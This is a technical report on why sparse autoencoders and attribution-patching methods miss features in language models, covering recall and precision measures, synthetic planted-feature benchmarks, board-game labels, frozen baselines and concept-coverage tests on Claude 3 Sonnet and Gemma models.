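# Features that sparse autoencoders and attribution methods miss, and how to recover them

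## What it means for an interpretability method to miss a feature

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. Much of its work on language models relies on sparse autoencoders, which break the network's internal state into a list of candidate features, and attribution methods, which rank features, or parts of the network, by their influence on a given output. Each tool returns a limited list, and the network may represent or use something that is not on it. This hardly matters to a researcher who only wants a few good examples of what a model represents, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from a feature's absence from the list. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the tracking of bias or deceptive behaviour as a case where such a conclusion would have to hold.

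### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Researchers most often study activations in the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and the usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state this linear representation hypothesis as

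$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of that feature on that input.

In superposition, a network represents more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up part of the others. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the readouts along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting negative readouts to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If two features are present with strength $t$, the same rule returns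 $t/2$ for each of them, half the true value. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features. Superposition therefore works only to the extent that features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and even then a few combinations may be impossible to recover.

### The sparse autoencoder

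Nobody knows a trained network's features in advance, so researchers estimate the directions from a large sample of activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a single hidden layer, usually far wider than the activation itself:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of latent strengths, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength. All the directions together form the dictionary. The average number of active latents per input is the L0, and the part that the reconstruction leaves over, $h - \hat h$, is the residual (which has nothing to do with the residual stream). In the original design, training minimises

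$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

with every $d_i$ held to length one. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, favours few and weak latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The common variants differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and is trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes more values to zero but also shrinks the values of the latents that still fire. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each input, so it needs no L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta$ for each latent, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives its formula as $x\,H(x-\theta)$, where $H$ is one when $x$ is above the threshold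 and zero when it is below.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) supposed that each activation is a sparse combination of unknown network features, and they wanted a dictionary with a close match for every one of those features. The training loss has no term that requires this completeness. Missing a rare feature adds only a little reconstruction error, on the few inputs where the feature occurs.

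Large dictionaries also leave some of the activations unexplained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third in the residual. They call their latents "features", as many papers do. This report keeps the two terms separate because a latent may not match a feature of the network.

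### Components, patching and circuits

Attribution methods treat the model as a graph of components, such as attention heads (units that move information between token positions), neurons or SAE latents, often with a separate copy of each component for each position in the prompt. Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. In one test in *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the model has to name the country a city is in. The clean prompt names Barcelona, and the contrasting prompt names Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then repeats the Barcelona run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing run, and records the change in the log probability of "Spain".

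Write $a$ for the component's activation on the clean prompt, $\delta$ for the change to its value on the contrasting prompt, and $M$ for the output metric. The exact effect $\Delta$ and its first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Measuring the exact effect of each component requires another run of the model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron components for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, which is too many to test one by one. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation, and it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to do this for all components. The estimate extrapolates linearly from the clean run, so it can be wrong wherever the true response is nonlinear.

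SAE latents fit the same scheme. Cunningham and colleagues patched a set $F$ of latents by adding the change in their strengths to the activation, $h' = h + \sum_{j \in F}(z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$. This edit leaves the SAE's residual unchanged, so a feature in the residual is not a candidate, and no ranking of latents, however accurate, can find it.

Researchers use these scores to propose a circuit, the subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a given behaviour, but the scores alone do not establish one. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) say that establishing a directed circuit also requires testing the dependencies between its parts, and that attribution over the connections only helps to pick candidates for those tests.

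### Dictionary misses, encoding misses and ranking misses

A method can miss a feature when the dictionary is learned, when the encoder processes a particular input, or when someone ranks the encoder's outputs. The feature "this word starts with S" can illustrate all three. Chanin and colleagues prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B to give the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, to detect each letter, then looked for the SAE latent closest to the probe's direction.

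A dictionary miss occurs when no latent in the dictionary matches the feature. If the S feature were missing, a probe would classify S-words well, but every latent would lie far from the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues did not have this problem, because one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out for each letter. Rarer features are more likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of them. This figure may understate how many boroughs have latents, because the search covered only the five most active latents on the final token of a prompt and would have missed any that ranked lower or were inactive there. The reconstruction can also keep the information without a dedicated latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would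 together identify New York City.

In an encoding miss, the matching latent exists but does not fire on an input where the feature is present. This happened to the S feature in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", even though the probe can classify the token and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", supplies the S direction instead. Chanin and colleagues call this effect absorption.

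In a ranking miss, a latent or component affects the output but scores too low to be selected. Chanin and colleagues found latent 1085 by setting individual latents to zero on "short" and measuring how the model's preference for the letter S changed. Zeroing 1085 had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. If a researcher had instead ranked the latents by gradient, and the gradient for 1085 had been close to zero on the clean run, the latent would have scored near zero and fallen below the cut-off. The resulting circuit would have had no route from "short" to "S", even though the dictionary contained the latent and it was active.

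Each kind of miss needs a different repair. A dictionary miss needs a new direction, which might come from a larger dictionary, other training data or a second dictionary fitted to the residual. In an encoding miss, the direction is already available. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the encoder predicts all latent strengths in one pass to avoid the computation of solving a separate optimisation problem for each input. Solving that problem properly may activate a latent that the encoder left off. It probably would not help with "short", though, because latent 1085 already contributes the S direction there. Activating 6510 as well would add to the sparsity penalty and do little or nothing for the reconstruction. The problem in that case is the directions the SAE learned, so the repair has to start with training. A ranking miss needs a better measurement of effects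 and no change to the SAE.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries covered more concepts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested how reliably latents fire on new text that resembles their known activating examples. Across seven SAE variants, average reliability fell as the SAEs grew wider. Widening a dictionary to fill its gaps may therefore produce more latents that fire less reliably on average. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend diagnosing the suspected bottleneck while holding other conditions equal, because a failed search for a feature is not enough to identify the cause.

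### Recall, precision and the outside reference

The usual measures come from classification. Let TP be the number of true items that a method found, FN the true items that it missed, and FP the items that it reported wrongly. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = 1 - \text{recall}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 S-words, and a latent fires on 800 of them and on 100 other words. Its recall is 0.80, its false-negative rate is 0.20, and its precision is 0.89. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.84. Latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81, but we can't tell from that score alone how many of its errors are misses and how many are false alarms. The split depends heavily on sparsity. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to learn first-letter latents with high precision and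 low recall, and that the reverse is true of SAEs with a high L0.

Recall is measured over different items for each kind of miss. For encoding misses, the items are inputs on which one feature is present. For dictionary misses, they are the features themselves. For ranking misses, they are components whose true effect exceeds some cut-off, which the researcher has to choose because effects come in all sizes. A recall figure means little unless the reader knows which items were counted. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial activations whose true features are known, scores each latent as a classifier for its best-matching feature and averages over latents. This average leaves out any feature that is not the best match for some latent, so average recall can be high even when the dictionary is missing many features.

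False positives are easier to find than false negatives because they appear in the method's output. To check whether a latent fires where it should not, a researcher can read the text on which it fires. Templeton and colleagues automated this by having a language model grade roughly 1,000 activations of a latent against its description. They reported more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, since that requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. Kramár and colleagues found the same asymmetry in attribution patching. They exposed false positives by patching the highest-scoring components exactly, but finding every false negative that way would mean patching all the components, which attribution patching is designed to avoid.

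Inspecting a latent's activating examples can even be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, so its activating examples look clean. But it doesn't fire on all apostrophes, because other latents cover contexts such as "don't" and "we'll". Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, Tian and colleagues found 82 (about 6%) that fired on no more than half of the new texts written to resemble their activating examples. A reader could not have picked out those latents from the original examples.

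Counting misses thus requires a reference from outside the method, such as a set of features planted in artificial data, a probe trained on labelled examples, newly written text, or exact patching of every component in a model small enough to allow it. All of these references can be questioned. For example, Shi and colleagues describe two sparse features that share a single dimension with opposite signs. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rare, while the best linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either. A linear probe's poor score therefore does not prove that a feature is absent, and a miss rate based on probes leaves out any features the probes could not detect.

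### Correction and re-selection

Most attempts to recover missed features add a second stage to an existing SAE or set of scores. Re-selection chooses again among the existing latents or components, for instance by solving the sparse coding problem on each input with the dictionary fixed. Correction changes the scores or adds directions that the first stage lacked. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the gradient estimate with a second-order term, $\hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes near the clean run. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) bases its correction on a small number of exact patches. Training a second dictionary on the residual is also a correction, since it adds new directions.

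Re-selection can only recover features that already have matching latents in the dictionary. If a dictionary has matching latents for 60% of the features in some category, re-selection cannot recover dedicated latents for the other 40%. Exact patching of a shortlist of components has a similar limit, since it can remove false positives but cannot restore a component that was never on the list. Correction can go past this limit, but it produces more false positives. Re-selection can also activate a wrong latent, but a researcher could have examined that latent beforehand because the dictionary is fixed. A direction newly fitted to the residual could not have been examined beforehand and may describe only noise, so it has to be tested before anyone counts it as a recovered feature.

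## Measuring misses where the true features are known

Researchers who generate artificial activations, instead of taking them from a trained network, know every feature in them and which inputs each feature fires on. They can therefore compute recall exactly, over all the features. But the resulting miss rate applies to a language model only to the extent that the artificial activations resemble the model's own.

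### Planting features and looking for them

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is one with probability $p_i$ and zero otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random positive strength. In one version of the data, every feature had the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ran from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real networks. In both versions, about 20 features were active per input on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

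After training, the researcher compares each planted feature with its nearest latent. With all directions at length one, the score of feature $i$ is

$$r_i = \max_j \langle f_i, d_j \rangle$$

and the feature counts as found if $r_i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. For a group $B$ of features that fire about equally often, recall is the share of the group with $r_i \ge \tau$. Reporting it group by group matters because an average over all features can combine near-complete recovery of the common ones with no recovery of the rest.

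Cosine matching detects only dictionary misses. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* argues from a theoretical analysis that even an SAE with the correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction may activate the wrong latents. Counting these encoding misses also requires comparing the planted features' firings with the latents' firings on fresh data. Counting ranking misses requires a network with a known circuit.

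### The threshold and the matching rule

A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to a feature has 64% of its squared length along that feature, and a latent with a cosine of 0.9 has 81%. Both cosines are far above chance, since the nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.35 to a given feature.

The choice of threshold matters most for merged features. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both features count as found at a threshold of 0.7 and as missed at 0.8. But in a space as small as 100 dimensions, a feature and its closest neighbour have a cosine of about 0.35, and a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.82 with each. One merged latent can therefore count as finding both features even at a threshold of 0.8, though at 0.9 it would usually count as finding neither.

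Korznikov and colleagues match each feature to its nearest latent, so a single latent can be matched to several features. *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark with artificial activations, instead pairs latents and features one to one, choosing the pairs that maximize the total absolute cosine. A latent that merges several features therefore counts as finding at most one. The benchmark's recovery score is the average cosine over the matched pairs, so it leaves out unmatched features, as does its average recall. The standard setting has 16,384 features and an SAE with 4,096 latents. An SAE that learned the 4,096 most frequent features exactly would get a perfect recovery score of 1.0 while missing three quarters of the features.

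*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses stricter criteria in its simulations. A feature passes the geometric test if some latent reaches an absolute cosine of 0.9 with it. The firing test requires latents and features to pair one to one, with each latent predicting its feature's firing at an F1 of at least 0.8 on held-out examples. When features are nested, the test removes the parent's direction from both the child feature and the latent before comparing them, so that a shared parent component cannot produce a match. Recovery percentages measured under such different criteria are not comparable, even for the same SAE.

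### High explained variance with few features found

Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders. Matryoshka trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes general features into the first latents. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8.

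With long-tailed frequencies, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9% of the features, a false-negative rate of over 90%, while TopK recovered 43%, a rate of 57%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found somewhat more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

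These percentages count every feature equally, however rarely it fires. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the top 7 to 9% would account for 50 to 59% of all firings in this data, and TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. These SAEs would then be much more useful to a researcher who wants to know what is active on a typical input than to one looking for a rare behaviour.

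A rough calculation suggests that in a space this small, an SAE can easily explain two thirds of the variance with almost none of the right directions. The best of 3,200 random directions captures about a tenth of an arbitrary vector's squared length. Twenty of them, chosen one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left over, could explain more than 80% of it. An explained variance of 67% is therefore no evidence that the SAE found any planted feature.

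TopK found nearly all the features when they were equally frequent, so the data contained enough information to recover them, and overlap between the directions cannot by itself explain why the other architectures failed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves training less room to settle on an alternative set of directions. This is plausible, but the comparison of architectures does not isolate the cause.

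### Benchmarks with correlated and nested features

*SynthSAEBench* adds some of the structure that independent random features lack. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on an average input, and their firing frequencies follow a power law. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can fire only when its parent does and siblings never fire together. The benchmark also adds random correlations between the features' firings.

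None of the SAEs trained on this data classified the planted features as well as a linear probe. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974, with a recall of 0.968. As L0 increased, the SAEs' recall rose and their precision fell, as Chanin and colleagues found for first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B.

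The benchmark also shows more clearly than the first experiment that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the remaining error. They explained the most variance of any architecture but had poor matched cosines and F1 scores. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Their more flexible encoder was evidently using accidental overlaps to improve the fit.

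Rankings of architectures are less stable. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark and again found TopK the best, with an average nearest cosine of 0.64 at 20 active latents, against 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka had ranked first in the benchmark creators' own test. The two groups used different scores and training settings. The benchmark's creators tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka an extra loss term to revive inactive latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment. A low score may therefore reflect how an architecture was trained as much as the architecture itself.

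In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test a model that replaces the encoder with repeated inference on each input and also changes how the dictionary learns. They report that it recovers the dictionary and rare features better than standard SAEs do, and that its advantage grows as the features overlap more. At least some of the misses in these benchmarks are therefore due to the learning method and not to a limit in the data.

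### Labels from board games

Before the large synthetic benchmarks, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used a setting between artificial activations and natural language. It studied two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from chess games and one from Othello games. The rules determine the board after every move, so a program can label each activation with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". There are 768 such properties for chess (64 squares × 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello (64 squares × 2 disc colours).

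For each property $g$ in a set $G$, the coverage score takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves as a classifier, and then averages:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

The classifier $\phi_{i,t}$ predicts that the property holds when latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum activation. Board reconstruction, a second score, allows several latents to share the work. It predicts a property whenever any latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for that property fires. Karvonen and colleagues report these best results for piece positions:

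| | Chess coverage | Othello coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The probes show that the information was linearly present in the activations, so the SAEs' low coverage reflects a failure to give each property its own latent. But the SAEs still kept much of the information, spread across several latents. A latent for a common configuration of pieces may predict a knight on f3 with high precision but fire on only some of the positions that have one. Several such latents together can reconstruct the board well, even though no single latent fires on every position with the knight.

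Coverage is an average of F1 scores, so a coverage of 0.48 does not mean that the SAE found 48% of the properties. Even a latent that fired on every position would score $2p/(1+p)$ for a property true on a share $p$ of positions, or 0.67 for a property true half the time. One latent can also be the best match for several properties. People who know the games chose the list of properties, but the network may represent the board using other properties. A latent could then match one of the network's features without raising coverage.

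### Frozen baselines on a language model

No complete list of a language model's features exists, so researchers usually judge its SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs that had learned hardly any directions would fail these tests. They trained standard SAEs and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The frozen decoder keeps its directions at their random initial values. The soft-frozen decoder can change each direction, but the result must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the initial direction. The frozen encoder keeps its random input weights and learns only thresholds and output directions.

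The table gives their averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier detects concepts such as sentiment or profession from one or five selected latents; guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

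| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In an automated interpretability test, one language model describes a latent and another predicts from the description when the latent fires. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on this test and the trained SAE scored 0.90, each in a single run.

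No single baseline in the table matches trained SAEs on every test, so the table doesn't fully support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but falls well behind on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across both models and all the layers they tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

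The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its latents have practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature direction exactly. But a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction. That is below a recovery threshold of 0.8, but training could still have partly aligned the latent with a real feature. With a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with an arbitrary direction, the baseline still scored 0.68 on causal editing and 0.64 on probing with one latent. So the objection weakens their result, but an SAE can still do fairly well on these tests with directions that match no feature closely.

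Researchers can use artificial data to check the tests themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their scores on adapted versions of standard tests with how well they recovered the true features. Probing with four latents ranked the SAEs reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and matched cosine for single features within the dictionary's reach. With sixteen latents, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another test deletes latents linked to a misleading attribute and measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears. On that test, an SAE built from the true directions and true firings scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SAEs with similar scores on such tests can therefore differ greatly in what they miss.

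On Gemma-2-2B, frozen TopK SAEs again came close to trained ones on the tests. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's strong recovery of planted features is an artifact of the simple synthetic setup. But if the tests cannot confirm that an SAE has recovered a model's features, they also cannot rule it out, so whether TopK recovers more of a real model's features remains an open question.

### From artificial data to a language model

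*SynthSAEBench* describes its benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails where features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This reasoning holds only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one in other respects. The experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions is probably harder in one respect, because its features overlap more. Overlap between random directions falls with the inverse square root of the dimension but grows very slowly with the number of features. In that experiment, a planted feature's closest neighbour lies at an absolute cosine of about 0.36. With the same 32 features per dimension in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.09. The crowding therefore comes mainly from the low dimension rather than the high ratio of features to dimensions. The figure for the SynthSAEBench model is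 about 0.15, which *SynthSAEBench* estimates a billion features would produce in a model of Gemma-2-2B's size. The share of active features also differs, with 20 active for 100 dimensions in the 3,200-feature experiment and 34 for 768 in SynthSAEBench.

Random directions may also make the problem easier than it is in a real network. They spread out almost as evenly as possible, whereas related concepts in a trained model may lie close together. Neither experiment models such clusters. Korznikov and colleagues also made recovery easier by adding no noise and by giving the SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, which nobody knows for a language model.

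They also argue that correlated firing, which they left out, would only make the problem harder. The SynthSAEBench tests partly support this. For most SAEs, stronger correlations slightly worsened classification, measured by F1 score, but improved reconstruction, measured by explained variance. The effect was small compared with that of overlap, although the nesting already built into the data is an extreme form of correlation.

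Since these choices affect recovery in different directions, 7 to 9% is not an estimate of how much an SAE recovers from a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment with 128 features in 42 dimensions in which recovery also depended on the range of firing frequencies that the training method set as targets for its latents. They treat this as evidence that recovery is sensitive to the settings, not as evidence about rare features of language. The planted features all fired about equally often, on roughly 9% of inputs, so the data had no long tail of rare features to recover.

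## Measuring misses in a real language model

The outside reference for a language model is usually a list of human concepts that supervised probes indicate the model represents. The miss rate is the share of those concepts that no single latent, or no small group of latents, can detect.

### From a concept list to a miss rate

The researcher should write the list of concepts before looking at the SAE, because a list compiled by browsing latents would consist mostly of concepts the SAE had found. The list should include both rare and common concepts and record how often each occurs in ordinary text, because an SAE that misses few common concepts may still miss many rare ones.

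For each concept, the researcher collects texts with and without it, similar in length, format and subject, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. The researcher then trains a probe on the raw activations, at the same layer and token position as the SAE. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The researcher includes a concept in the count only if its probe reaches a stated AUC on the test set.

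The search for matching latents comes next. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank the latents by how much their average strength differs between positive and negative training examples:

$$s_i = \left|\, \bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-} \right|$$

They then trained a classifier on the $k$ latents with the largest differences. This ranking favours latents that fire strongly, so it can miss one that fires weakly but reliably. To find the best single latent, they therefore tested each of the top 128 separately. Another way to choose a group of latents is to fit a classifier with an L1 penalty, which sets most latents' weights to zero. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both methods in 2025 and got similar results.

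The latents need to be chosen without using the test set, because the best of many candidates will look good by luck. If 131,000 latents fired as independent noise, the best one would reach an AUC of about 0.75 on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, but only about 0.5 on fresh examples.

Finally, the researcher counts the concepts for which the chosen latents fall short of the stated score on the test set.

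### A worked example

Suppose a researcher lists 200 concepts and requires a test AUC of 0.95 from probes and latents alike. Probes reach it for 180 concepts. A single latent reaches it for 108 of those, and a group of up to five latents reaches it for 144, including the 108. The two miss rates are

$$\frac{180-108}{180} = 40\%, \qquad \frac{180-144}{180} = 20\%$$

The count excludes the 20 concepts without a successful probe. The model may not represent them at that layer, it may represent them in a way a linear probe cannot read, or the probe may have had too few examples.

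The two rates differ by 36 concepts that a few latents can detect together but none can detect alone. Absorption can cause this, and so can composition, as in the New York City example. Someone reading through the latents one at a time would miss these concepts, since no latent's activating examples would show the whole concept, but someone who only needs the information to be somewhere in the SAE's output could locate it with labelled data.

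Groups of five latents also fail on the other 36 concepts. The information may be spread over more latents, or the SAE may have left it in the residual. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction helps distinguish these cases. If it does as well as the probe on raw activations, the reconstruction contains the information and five latents were too few. If it does clearly worse, the SAE has lost some of the information.

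Neither miss rate distinguishes a dictionary miss from an encoding miss. To tell them apart, the researcher can compare the probe's direction with the latents' directions, as Chanin and colleagues did for first-letter features.

The figures also carry sampling error. If the 180 concepts were a random sample of some larger class, the 95% margins of error would be about 7 percentage points on the first rate and 6 on the second. The cut-off matters too, because a concept whose probe scores 0.96 and whose best latent scores 0.94 counts as a miss even though the latent is nearly as good. Reporting the rates at several cut-offs shows how many misses are this close. Repeating the search with an untrained dictionary also helps, since Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions came close to trained ones on some probing tests.

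### The completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used a simpler procedure in 2024, without probes or labelled data sets. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it. A human rater then checked whether any explanation described the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one that mentioned such physicists, "especially" Feynman, would barely pass.

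The 60% figure for the London boroughs comes from this test. The evidence that the model represented all of the boroughs was that it could list them. A probe would give stronger evidence, because a model can know a fact without representing it at the middle layer on the last token of a particular prompt. The test may therefore have overstated the miss rate. It may also have understated it, because one prompt was enough for a concept to pass and the test didn't measure how reliably a latent fires.

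Templeton and colleagues then studied 100 to 200 concepts in each of four more categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word could express and that varied widely in frequency. They estimated frequency by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data for the word with a space on either side, which overcounted a few concepts, such as the element lead.

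Concepts that appeared more often in the text were more likely to have a latent. The SAEs almost always had a latent for elements that the text mentioned frequently, but not for those it rarely mentioned. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and the larger ones covered rarer concepts. But many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

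The number of live latents predicted coverage well. In each SAE, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE and a little less than one in a million for the smallest. A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably have a latent in the largest SAE but not in the smallest. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. They infer that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

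This extrapolation goes far beyond the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, and the count of live latents is also uncertain. A latent that fired only on a concept occurring once in 12 million tokens would have about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, and so of being counted as dead. Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training data or in Claude's mattered. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other.

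### Sparse probing on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents with probes on a much wider range of concepts. They used the language model Gemma-2-9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising the phrase "living room" to identifying politicians and front-page headlines. Their SAEs for layer 20 had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They compared classifiers trained on groups of 16 or 128 latents with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Every classifier used only the activation at the last token of the text.

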